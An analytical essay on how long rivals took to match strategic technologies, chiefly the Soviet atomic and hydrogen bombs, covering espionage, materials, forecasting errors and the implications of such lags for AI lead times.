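# How long rivals took to match the first inventor of strategic technologies, and what this implies for AI

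## What a replication lag is and how to date one

A replication lag is the time between a leader reaching a milestone in a powerful technology and a rival matching it. The leader is the first country or firm to reach the milestone, and a rival is a competitor trying to reach the same one. The milestone is a dated achievement, such as a first test, a first deployment, or a score on a benchmark. When there are several rivals, the lag is measured to the first match, because that is when the leader's monopoly ends.

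Economists studied replication lags long before the question arose for AI. In *International trade and technical change* (1961), Posner used them to explain part of the trade between similar rich countries. A country that innovates can export the new good until others can reproduce it. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time from a new product's commercial launch to the first entry by competitors for 46 major innovations in the United States. The average fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967–86. They attributed most of the fall to easier transfer of knowledge and skills between firms. However, competitors can examine a commercial product as soon as it goes on sale, while a government with a secret weapon gives its rivals no specimen to study.

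AI strategists ask how long rivals take to catch up because several of their plans depend on the leader's lead time. Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before AI models reach critical levels of capability would allow much safer development, and that developers could gain this time without giving up the American lead. The safety researcher Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans partly by the lead time each one needs. In one plan, the US government secures one to three years for safety work; in another, a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead over China in AI research at a few months and calls it illusory if China can steal the models or train its own on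 their outputs (distillation). The most extreme worry is that the leader could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom thinks a large enough gap between AI projects could produce such an advantage. The gap would have to last long enough for the leader to turn its technical lead into power.

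### The two parts of a lag

A replication lag is the sum of two periods:

replication lag = start delay + build time

The start delay is the time from the leader's success until the rival begins a full-scale effort. The build time is the time from then until the rival succeeds. If the rival began that effort before the leader succeeded, the start delay is negative.

Suppose, with invented dates, that the leader succeeds in January 2000. Country A ignores the technology until January 2002, then works on it for five years and succeeds in January 2007. Its lag is 2 + 5 = 7 years. Country B had the same idea as the leader and began in January 1997. It also needs five years, so it succeeds in January 2002, and its lag is −3 + 5 = 2 years. Both countries worked at the same speed. Treating B's two-year lag as the time needed to reproduce the technology would underestimate that time by three years.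 If B had needed only three years, its lag would have been zero, and if it had needed less, B would have been the leader.

Interpreting the lag also requires knowing when the leader started and how long it took. If the leader began in January 1996 and took four years, then B started one year later and took one year longer, which adds up to the same two-year lag. When both sides start early, the lag mostly reflects who started first and who had more money and skill, so it is weak evidence about how easy the technology is to copy.

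The equation is true by definition, but its terms are less certain than the total lag. Large programmes tend to grow out of small ones, so the date on which an effort became "full-scale" is a matter of judgement. Moving that date by a year shifts a year from one term to the other and leaves the lag unchanged. A negative start delay also does not show that the rival worked independently, since it may have been reading the leader's papers or private communications throughout.

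The best survey evidence on build time comes from civilian industry. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked executives how long a firm would need to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to have a significant effect on the market. For a major new product without a patent, the median answer was one to three years in 89 of 129 lines of business, under a year in 25, and more than three years in 13. In the other two, the executives thought timely duplication impossible. The unpatented figures are the relevant ones because a hostile state has little reason to respect a patent. The most common estimate of the cost of duplicating such a product was 51 to 75 percent of what the innovator had spent on research and development. These are opinions about build time alone, whereas the interval that Agarwal and Gort observed also includes any time competitors spent waiting to see if the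 product would sell. Their 3.4 years is a little longer than most of the executives' estimates, as one would expect, but the products differ, so the difference between the figures is not a reliable measure of waiting time.

### Choosing the milestone

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what it means to lead in AI: on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long. The same difficulty arises with older technologies, where the lag between two countries can differ depending on which milestone is compared. In this invented example, a rival follows a leader through four milestones.

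| Milestone | Leader | Rival | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 2000 | 2004 | 4 years |
| First version fit for use | 2003 | 2005 | 2 years |
| First deployment | 2004 | 2008 | 4 years |
| 100 units in service | 2006 | 2016 | 10 years |

The rival quickly turned its demonstration into something usable, perhaps because it had watched the leader do so, but was then slow to build factories. All four lags are correct, and which one matters depends on the question. A physicist who wants to know how hard the underlying problem was will look at the demonstration, while a general who fears an attack cares about deployment and numbers. The serious mistake is to take the leader's date from one row and the rival's from another. That can give a lag of eight years, from the leader's demonstration to the rival's deployment, or no lag, from the leader's deployment to the rival's demonstration.

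It is hard to date when a rival's stockpile equals the leader's, because that day depends partly on what the leader does in the meantime. If the leader stops building, the rival looks fast. Using a fixed quantity, such as the hundred units in the table, avoids this problem. Quantity also matters in AI, because the owner of a trained model can run many copies of it if it has enough computers. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's computing power for AI, so even if benchmarks showed no lag between the two countries' models, the United States could still put roughly nine times as much AI to work.

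A second choice is whether the rival must produce the same thing or only something that does the same job. Levin and colleagues describe a similar problem in patent law, where it is fairly easy to decide whether two molecules are identical but much harder to decide whether parts of two complex systems do the same work in much the same way. In their survey, 60 percent of industries gave a rating above five, on a seven-point scale, to competitors' ability to "invent around" patents, or get the same result by a legally different route. For most strategic purposes, function is the better test. A rival whose aircraft flies as far and as fast has caught up, even if the design is different. An exact copy is still of interest because it reveals where the design came from. The choice of test can change the date by years, and the date of the Soviet hydrogen bomb is still disputed because it depends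 on which device counts as a match.

How to date a lag also depends on whether the technology keeps improving. A first test happens on a certain day, and a rival either has or has not matched it. But engines, chips and AI models keep improving, so a rival that reaches the leader's 2000 level in 2004 may still be well behind. One can date a lag for each level separately, and a series of such lags shows whether the rival is gaining. The advantage that a lag gives the leader depends on how fast the technology improves. A rival one year behind has half the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but only a sixteenth if it doubles every three months. If progress speeds up, a rival's disadvantage can therefore grow even while its lag stays constant. RAND, the American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an extreme version of this in artificial general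 intelligence, where the leader reinvests its gains so effectively that the gap keeps widening and rivals can no longer catch up.

### Rivals that never arrive

Lists of replication lags contain only the rivals that succeeded, which biases them. Suppose six countries could try to match a leader. Two succeed, after three and five years. One is still trying after ten years, one gives up after eight, and two never begin. The two successes average four years, which would be a poor forecast for a country about to start. The record should list the country still trying with a lag of at least ten years, which statisticians call a censored observation. It should also include the country that gave up, with its reasons if they are known.

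The two that never began provide no evidence about how long the work takes. They may have lacked the means. Levin and colleagues found that executives typically thought only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation in their industry. Or they may have lacked a motive, as allies of the leader often do. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models races between states for dangerous technologies mathematically, and gives the example that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with a new American weapon.

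Giving up is harder to interpret, because the leader's lead can be the cause. Stafford and colleagues compare the contestants to runners. Those far behind accept that they cannot win and stop trying, while those a little closer have reason to cut corners. Using a related model, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that a state may give up when it learns how far behind it is. If nobody matched a technology for twenty years, it may have been very hard to make, or rivals may have decided that it wasn't worth being second.

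The replication lag also depends on how many rivals are trying. The fastest of them sets it, so the first match will usually come sooner with ten equally able rivals than with two, even if the technology is no easier.

### What a rival needs and where it comes from

Most rivals get what they need through more than one channel. Levin and colleagues asked executives to rate seven ways of learning about a competitor's technology, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The average scores appear beside the corresponding channels. Espionage was not on the questionnaire.

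| Channel | What the rival gains | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Secret designs, documents or code, without the leader's consent | – | – |
| Publication | Papers and talks open to anyone | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Hardware | A captured or purchased specimen to take apart | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| People | Hired or captured engineers who have done the work before | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Licensing | The leader's permission to use the technology, usually for a fee | 4.58 | 4.62 |
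| Independent work | Results from the rival's own laboratories | 4.76 | 5.00 |

Patent documents, also a form of publication, scored slightly lower than papers and meetings, and informal conversation with the innovator's staff came last at 3.64. Most of the differences are small, and a state at war has options that a firm does not, but two of the results make sense outside the survey. First, taking a specimen apart was clearly more useful for learning about products than about processes, because the object shows what the leader made but much less about how. Second, the executives rated their firms' own research as the best way to learn about someone else's technology, since a firm without good engineers cannot do much with a stolen drawing. Economists call the ability to use other people's technology absorptive capacity, and a rival builds it largely by doing its own research.

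Some of the leader's knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and find it hard to write down. It transfers best when the people who have it move, so a rival may want the engineers even when it already has the blueprints.

Rivals learn different kinds of things through these channels. The simplest is that the technology is possible. A leader reveals this by succeeding in public, even if it guards every document. A rival government that doubted whether to spend the money can now drop its doubts, and its engineers know that the problem has at least one solution. This mainly affects the start delay. News that the leader is trying can have the same effect before the leader succeeds, making the start delay negative.

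Knowing how to do it requires much more knowledge, including the design, the order of the steps, the tolerances and the mistakes to avoid. This knowledge shortens the build time. Understanding how a device works comes well before being able to produce one. When the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed ten industries, the median respondent in all but one thought that rivals usually knew the nature and operation of a new product within six to twelve months. Levin and colleagues, who cite this result, point out that duplication generally took longer. They also found that some products, including guided missiles, were very expensive to duplicate despite weak patent protection, and they suggest that the products' complexity made reverse engineering costly.

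A rival may know all this and still lack the materials and machines. Stafford and colleagues, following Allen and Chan, note that thieves who steal the design of a physical weapon still need the right materials and manufacturing capability to build it, whereas thieves who steal the code of a cyberweapon have the weapon itself. A large AI model falls somewhere in between. Anyone who copies the file of trained parameters has the model, but needs many chips to run it for many users.

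### Time saved

The time saved by a particular channel, such as spies or captured engineers, is how much longer the rival would have taken without it. Unlike a lag, which is calculated from the dates of two events that happened, time saved is a counterfactual estimate, and it is only as good as the account of what the rival would have done instead.

The arithmetic can also mislead, because the time saved by stealing a design depends on what else was holding the rival up. Suppose a rival needs a design and a factory, and works on both at once. The factory takes four years. If the design would have taken three years of the rival's own research, stealing it saves no time, because the rival must still wait for the factory. If the design would have taken six years, stealing it saves two.

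The time saved by each channel also can't simply be added up to get the total. If a spy and a hired engineer both supply a fact that the rival would otherwise have needed three years to discover, removing either source alone would cause no delay, but removing both would cause a three-year delay. Such overlap is probably common. In the survey by Levin and colleagues, industries that learned a lot from publications and meetings also tended to learn a lot from conversations and from hiring competitors' staff.

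A good estimate is therefore a range, given with its assumption about what would have happened otherwise. It also helps to know who made the estimate, because an intelligence service has reason to think the papers it stole saved years of work, and the engineers who received them have reason to say they would have succeeded without them.

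## The atomic bomb and the Soviet copy

The United States detonated the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. The replication lag, and so the American nuclear monopoly, lasted just over 49 months. Choosing a milestone is fairly straightforward here because both dates are first tests and the Soviet bomb was a deliberate copy of the American one.

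An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. The hardest part of making one is obtaining material that will sustain an explosive chain reaction. One route is to separate uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. The other is to make plutonium from natural uranium in a nuclear reactor. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, followed both routes at once, and American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022), 80 percent of the project's money went to the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which existed mainly to produce uranium-235 and plutonium, and 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

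### Dividing up the 49 months

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet leadership made the bomb its highest priority. The State Defense Committee (GKO), the small group through which Stalin had run the war, issued the decree *On a Special Committee Under the GKO's Auspices* (1945), putting the project under Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the secret police. If the decree is taken as the project's start, the start delay was 35 days and the build time was four years and nine days.

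The same committee had already restarted uranium research in September 1942 with the decree *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942), and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge a few months later. Counting from that decree makes the start delay minus 34 months and the build time almost seven years. August 1945 is the better date for a full-scale effort because the wartime project was so small. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, who wrote a standard history of the Soviet bomb, estimates that the project involved about a thousand people or fewer in early 1945. That May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more people for the main laboratory. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people.

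Ord dates the major American commitment from September 1942, 34 months before Trinity. The Soviet Union therefore began its full-scale effort about 35 months after the United States and took about 14 months longer to build a bomb. Most of the lag came from the later start. The longer Soviet build time is still striking, since Soviet scientists had a tested design and knew that it worked. However, they were working in a country that had lost some 26 million people in the war. According to the historian Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. The political scientist Jacques Hymans attributes much of the slowness of later programmes to bad management.

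Hiroshima, rather than espionage, made the start delay so short. In July 1941 the secret MAUD report, by a committee of British physicists, concluded that a bomb was feasible. John Cairncross, a British official spying for Moscow, passed on its conclusions that autumn, at about the time American scientists learned of them. The Soviet government did nothing, because the German army was approaching Moscow and Beria suspected that information this good was a trap. Research restarted a year later, after separate intelligence arrived about German work. A young physicist, Georgii Flerov, had also written to Stalin after noticing that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear physics. Even in the summer of 1945, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Stalin and his ministers were well informed about the Manhattan Project and felt no urgency. They had received secret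 reports for years, but agreed to pay for a crash programme only in the two weeks after Hiroshima was destroyed.

### What each channel supplied

The Soviet Union had strong physicists before its spies supplied useful information. Between 1939 and 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton worked out the conditions for a nuclear chain reaction and concluded that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tons. They started from an openly published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain. Peierls and a colleague used the same reasoning in the secret memorandum that led to the MAUD report. Holloway points out that such physicists could use stolen documents, and could have continued without them, though more slowly. But their knowledge had two large gaps. They had not thought of using plutonium, and they believed that a reactor would run only on enriched uranium, which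 they could not make.

According to Ord, spies filled both gaps in March 1943, and the information may have come from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who had fled to Britain. Fuchs joined the British bomb programme in 1941 and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. There he had access to the design of the plutonium bomb, and he passed on a detailed description of it. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was 19 when he decided to help the Soviet Union, independently supplied another. David Greenglass, a machinist, provided information on components. In 2019 two historians identified a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Project* (2019). A Soviet estimate put the material obtained through atomic espionage at about 10,000 typed pages.

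In the early 1950s, Time magazine's *Problem in Security* doubted that Fuchs could have conveyed such difficult material in full, because even two qualified physicists with plenty of time struggle to do that face to face. Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, told the journalist Higgins in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb* that his team had sketches but not all the calculations, so they repeated the American work, partly to make sure that the sketches were not disinformation. Few of the team knew where the ideas came from. Kurchatov read the intelligence reports and then suggested promising lines of research in seminars, which earned him a reputation for extraordinary intuition.

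Khariton and his colleagues were reluctant to abandon the bomb they had been designing themselves. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa complained to Stalin that copying the American design would be slow and expensive. After Hiroshima, copying prevailed as the safer course, because the scientists could have lost their freedom or their lives if a test failed. The USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (June 1946) assigned a new design bureau to develop equivalents of the two American bombs.

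The American government also published a good deal itself. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected its scientists to talk once they went home, so he commissioned an official account, the Smyth Report, to mark what they could and could not discuss. It came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It covered uranium separation, reactors and plutonium production, but left out the most sensitive parts of the weapon design. Ord thinks it would have helped most programmes greatly but was of limited use to the Soviets, who mainly used it to check what their spies had told them. The one exception was a sentence in the first printing about a serious difficulty in running reactors, which the Americans cut from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, and the deletion showed them that the difficulty mattered.

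The Soviet Union took people, equipment and uranium from Germany. Holloway cites a figure of about 200 specialists. The most important was Nikolaus Riehl, who helped set up the production of uranium metal for the reactors and became a Hero of Socialist Labour in 1949. Pavel Oleynikov, who worked at one of the main Russian nuclear centres, judged that the Soviets could have built a bomb without German help but built it sooner because of it (The Moscow Times, 2019). The uranium probably helped more than the specialists. In 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went to Germany and found a hidden store of about a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which Khariton shipped home. Kurchatov reckoned that it saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

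### Was it the plants or the design?

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough uranium. It found large deposits in eastern Germany only in 1946, and it sent prospectors across Central Asia and prisoners into the mines. About half of the 600,000 people on the project in 1951 were mining uranium or looking for it. A review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books (1995) dates the start of the experimental reactor to December 1946 and that of the first plutonium-producing reactor to June 1948. Kurchatov's engineers then had to close the production reactor for repairs, and the plants for enriching uranium yielded no weapons material until 1951. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb for 1947, but the plutonium bomb was not ready until August 1949, long after the Soviets had obtained its design.

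The first American reactor began working on 2 December 1942, about 31 months before Trinity. The Soviets took about 32 months to get from their first reactor to their first bomb test, and were four years behind the Americans at both points. They knew the design but completed this second half of the work no faster than the Americans had, although they had far less industry to work with.

Estimates of the time espionage saved nonetheless start at about a year. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs alone had sped up the Soviet work by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Ord gives one to two years as a common estimate for all the spying. He adds that the historian Richard Rhodes prefers two, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of from American announcements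 in August 1945. Khariton told Higgins that the stolen plans brought the test forward by two or three years. Wellerstein (2015), a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks in *Why spy?* that the time saved is very hard to quantify, because the Soviets redid the work themselves and most of the labour in making a bomb goes into producing the fissile material.

The people with first-hand knowledge had reputations at stake. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) describes a bitter dispute in Russia over whether scientists or spies deserved the credit. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Yuri Smirnov rejected the claim that intelligence rather than physics had produced the first bomb. Khariton's estimate of two or three years is more persuasive because he had good reason to give a smaller number.

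The 1951 Soviet test also allows a rough check. That bomb was the Soviets' own design, lighter than the copy and twice as powerful. If they would not have had a working design until then without the spies, the stolen one saved them about two years, because the plutonium for a test was ready in 1949. That figure could be too high, since Khariton's team had put its own design aside to copy the American one, or too low, since they learned a great deal from building the copy. Rhodes's argument also needs some discounting, because the 29 months between March 1943 and August 1945 fell in wartime, when Kurchatov had few people and hardly any uranium, so he could not have used all of that head start.

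Espionage therefore seems to have saved the Soviet programme one to two years, with three as an upper limit. Without it, the lag would have been five or six years, perhaps seven. Uranium and reactors set the pace of the actual programme, but partly because the spies had removed the design as a possible cause of delay. The year saved by the German uranium cannot simply be added to the total, because having an experimental reactor earlier helped only to the extent that the mines and the production reactor could also be ready earlier.

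### Why the forecasts were wrong

Almost every American who made a forecast expected the atomic monopoly to last longer than it did. Gordin and the CIA historian Steury (2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*) collected the main estimates.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
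| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–53 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most likely |

The CIA repeated its 1948 estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. Senator Arthur Vandenberg was an exception to the general pattern. He guessed "perhaps two years" in December 1945, but within six months he had moved to a limit of five years.

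The mistake was mainly about uranium, which is fairly plentiful but which most experts thought was rare. An Anglo-American trust had quietly gained control of 97 percent of the known supply. American ore could contain 50 percent uranium or more, while the Soviets often had to use ore with 1 or 2 percent. Western analysts concluded that the Soviets faced a shortage that neither spies nor German scientists could help them overcome. But a government willing to use enough labour could make do with poor ore.

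The CIA had evidence of this but discounted it. In December 1946 an engineer from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. By January it was sending 30 tons a month, while the United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside a nuclear programme, and the quantity implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the shipments pointed to two large plutonium reactors. But they argued that Soviet ore reserves, which they had estimated from prewar geology, were too small to support such a project.

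The same June 1947 report contains a calculation that almost gave the right date. The analysts assumed that the Soviets had, at best, just got a small experimental reactor working, as the Americans had in December 1942. At the American pace, the Soviets could then have a bomb in January 1950, which the report treated as the earliest possible date. But the Soviet reactor had started six months before, in December 1946, and correcting that date moves the forecast to the summer of 1949. Steury blames the agency for relying on American experience, which made no allowance for espionage, German help or the knowledge that a bomb would work. The American timetable from first reactor to bomb, however, was accurate to within a month or so. The analysts erred by dating the Soviet reactor too late, and then by giving most weight to 1953.

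Gordin notices that the people with the most secret information tended to give the longest estimates. Groves knew about the uranium monopoly and knew better than anyone how much construction the bomb had required. He was right about what would hold the Soviets up, but he didn't foresee how far Stalin would go to overcome it, by starving the civilian economy, stripping factories from occupied countries and using forced labour. Groves also knew more than most about Soviet espionage but seems not to have allowed for it. The physicists thought the science was the main obstacle and knew that their Soviet colleagues were good at it. Their estimates were closer, though this reasoning was only partly correct.

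The forecasts were also ambiguous, since "five years" could mean five years to a reactor, a test or a stockpile. Gordin found that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. The number seemed more reliable than it was because so many informed people gave it.

### Britain, France and China

The next three countries to test a bomb help to show what the Soviet lag depended on.

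| Country | First test | Time after Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| France | February 1960 | 14 years 7 months |
| China | October 1964 | 19 years 3 months |

Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union did, even though it had by far the best start. It had produced the MAUD report while the American programme was still held up in committee, and during the war its scientists worked at Los Alamos with American permission. Fuchs was one of them, so he could also bring home to Britain whatever he gave to Moscow. Several of his colleagues returned with tacit knowledge from helping to build a bomb.

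Britain lacked the plants to produce material for a bomb. The material had come from American reactors and factories, and after the war the United States ended all classified cooperation with the British, according to Physics Today's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*. The British government decided to make its own bomb in January 1947, about 18 months after Trinity, and first had to build reactors and a plutonium works. Britain took almost six years to build its bomb, compared with four for the Soviet Union. Stalin had ordered Kurchatov to spare no expense, while Britain was nearly bankrupt and had a powerful ally whose bombs already offered some protection. The comparison therefore can't show how long a country in a hurry would need to build the plants alone. But it does show that even experienced bomb designers could not produce a weapon without them.

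France and China took longer than the Soviets to match Trinity largely because they started late. French physicists were among the leaders in 1939, when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team published measurements showing that a chain reaction was possible, but France did not commit to a weapon until the mid-1950s. China decided to build one in January 1955. Soviet specialists helped until Moscow withdrew support in 1959 and 1960, and China finished the work alone about four years later. Both countries had these longer lags even though they could draw on far more published science than Kurchatov had in 1943. Their lags are therefore better evidence of when governments wanted a bomb and could afford one than of how hard it was to copy.

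By the 1960s, enough physics was public that the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, the second American weapons laboratory, questioned how much secrecy still protected the bomb's design. In 1964 it began the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown country that might next acquire the bomb. It hired three young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design a bomb with a militarily useful yield using only unclassified sources. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's weapons experts told them what the result would have been. After about three person-years of work over two and a half years, they had a design that Livermore judged credible.

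Nobody built the physicists' bomb, and they did not have to find uranium, run a reactor or pay for either, because the exercise assumed that their imaginary country already had the material. They could also draw on two decades of publications, and they knew that others had succeeded. Ord calculates that the Manhattan Project took about 220,000 person-years, two thirds of them in construction.

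## The hydrogen bomb and the problem of dating a match

A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, uses the heat of an atomic explosion to make light nuclei fuse, which releases more energy. The United States tested the first large one, a device called Mike, in the Marshall Islands on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb on 12 August 1953 and a more advanced one on 22 November 1955. The replication lag was just over nine months if the 1953 bomb counts as a match for Mike, or about 37 months if only the 1955 bomb does.

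The two Soviet bombs worked on different principles. Mike had two stages, in which an atomic bomb compressed and ignited a separate charge of fusion fuel. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam devised this design at Los Alamos early in 1951, and its power has almost no upper limit. Mike exploded with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons). The Soviet bomb of 1953 had a single stage made of layers, so the physicist Andrei Sakharov named it Sloika, or layer cake. It yielded 0.4 megatons, 20 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb. Its designers hoped to build a much larger version, but by mid-1954 they had found it hard to get more than 0.5 to 1 megaton from a version small enough for a bomber unless they used very costly material. The bomb of 1955 had two stages, as Mike did. It fitted the same casing as the layer cake and yielded 1.6 megatons, although its designers had halved its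 power to protect the local population.

### Nine months or 37

Whether the layer cake was a hydrogen bomb is partly a matter of definition. Hans Bethe, who chaired the panel of American physicists that analysed its fallout, later called it "a big boosted fission weapon", meaning an atomic bomb in which some fusion makes the fission more efficient. The United States had already tested one in 1951. J. Carson Mark, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, saw no reason not to call the layer cake a hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein and the policy researcher Edward Geist point out in Physics Today that fusion supplied about 20 percent of the layer cake's energy, the same share as in Mike.

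The definition mattered politically because Teller blamed J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, and others for holding up the American programme after the war. The Soviet test nine months after Mike would have supported his complaint only if the device counted as a hydrogen bomb rather than a boosted bomb.

The layer cake was also a weapon, unlike Mike. It weighed about 4.5 tons, and an aircraft could drop it. Mike weighed some 80 tons, mostly because of the equipment that kept its fuel cold. According to *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (Goncharov, 1997), the Americans did not have enough of the lithium fuel for a practical bomb until the spring of 1954, when they began a new series of tests.

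| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fusion in a bomb test | May 1951 | August 1953 | 27 months |
| First two-stage test | November 1952 | November 1955 | 37 months |
| First test of a thermonuclear bomb light enough for an aircraft | March 1954 | August 1953 | Soviet Union first by 6 to 7 months |
| First test of a two-stage bomb light enough for an aircraft | March 1954 | November 1955 | 21 months |
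| First thermonuclear bomb dropped from an aircraft | 1956 | November 1955 | Soviet Union first |

The Soviet lead in the third row was less of an advantage than it appears. On 16 November 1952, two weeks after Mike, the United States tested an ordinary fission bomb with a yield of several hundred kilotons, about as powerful as the layer cake. In destructive power, the Soviet bomb was therefore nine months behind. The Soviets had designed a similar fission bomb by mid-1953 but never tested it.

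The two-stage tests are the right pair to compare when measuring how long a rival took to reproduce the American discovery. The 21-month gap is the better measure for multi-megaton bombs that aircraft could carry, because nobody could have dropped Mike on a city.

### Where the three years went

Most of the Soviet lag with the atomic bomb came from a late start, but the two countries began work on the hydrogen bomb almost together. On 31 January 1950, President Truman ordered the American work to continue, and on 26 February the Soviet Council of Ministers ordered a thermonuclear bomb. The start delay was minus 32 months, because the Soviet order came before the American Mike test. The Soviet build time was 69 months, compared with 33 months from Truman's order to Mike.

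The Soviet programme spent most of those 69 months working on a different design. Teller and Ulam described the two-stage design in a joint report in March 1951, and the United States tested it in the Mike shot about 20 months later. Soviet physicists reached the same design in March and April 1954 and also took roughly 20 months to test it, though their bomb, unlike Mike, could be dropped from an aircraft. Almost all of the Soviet lag was therefore the time they took to find the design.

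The layer cake helped them do this. According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* (1996), the Soviet government organised production of the lithium fuel for the layer cake in 1950. The United States did not start building its plant until May 1952. When the two-stage idea arrived, the Soviets already had the material and much of the mathematics. With the atomic bomb, by contrast, they had obtained the design years before they had the plutonium.

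But the layer cake also kept them from looking for the idea. A month after Mike, Beria told Kurchatov that finishing the layer cake was of the highest importance, because the Americans seemed to have tested something similar. In November 1953 the Council of Ministers ordered a larger version, which Sakharov had rashly promised, and Goncharov thinks this sidetracked the theorists. News of the American success made the Soviet leadership hurry, but they didn't learn from it that the layer cake was the wrong design to pursue.

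### Did Fuchs give it away?

Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviets at Los Alamos, attended a secret conference there on the hydrogen bomb in April 1946 and left two months later. At the time, Teller favoured a design called the Super, in which an atomic bomb would start a fusion reaction at one end of a long cylinder of fuel. Calculations in 1950 showed that it would probably not work. In a secret 1952 memorandum, Bethe argued that anything Fuchs had learned about the Super would have misled the Soviets, since the two-stage design was almost its opposite. Teller replied that the two designs were more alike than Bethe claimed. He also pointed out that Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had worked on a scheme to compress fusion fuel with radiation from an atomic bomb, as the two-stage design later did.

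Soviet sources give each of them some support. De Geer (2018), in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, recalls a 1996 conference at which Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence chief, showed sketches of this scheme and said he had collected the documents from Fuchs in London on 13 March 1948. The Soviets therefore had an important part of the answer three years before Teller and Ulam did. However, Goncharov, who helped design the 1955 bomb, found a December 1950 report that explains why they did not use it. The designers thought they could ignite the fuel more simply, so they kept Fuchs's scheme as a backup and never analysed it.

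The Soviets also spent years on their own version of the Super, which they called the Tube, and gave it up only around the end of 1953, three years after the Americans had lost faith in theirs. Bethe had written that the Soviets would waste a lot of effort if they followed Fuchs, and to some extent they did. But the documents of 1948 also prompted the first government resolutions on the subject and brought in the group of physicists that included Sakharov. Fuchs's information probably started the Soviet programme sooner and then helped to steer part of it towards a design that was abandoned, so it is uncertain whether it saved the Soviets time overall or lost them time.

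### Did the fallout?

Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, proposed a different source, the debris from the Mike test. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters debris around the world, and Mike's contained evidence that its fuel had been very strongly compressed. They argued that a competent Soviet group could have worked out the design from this evidence. Bethe told them he would expect the Soviets to need about three years to study the debris and build a bomb, though he admitted he could not prove they had done it.

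De Geer (1991), in *The Radioactive Signature of the Hydrogen Bomb*, doubted that the compression was enough of a clue to the design. Anyone interested could have calculated it from results that American scientists published in 1955 and 1962, yet the design stayed secret until 1979. He thought the debris held other, more revealing evidence, and still considered it highly probable that fallout had helped the hydrogen bomb spread.

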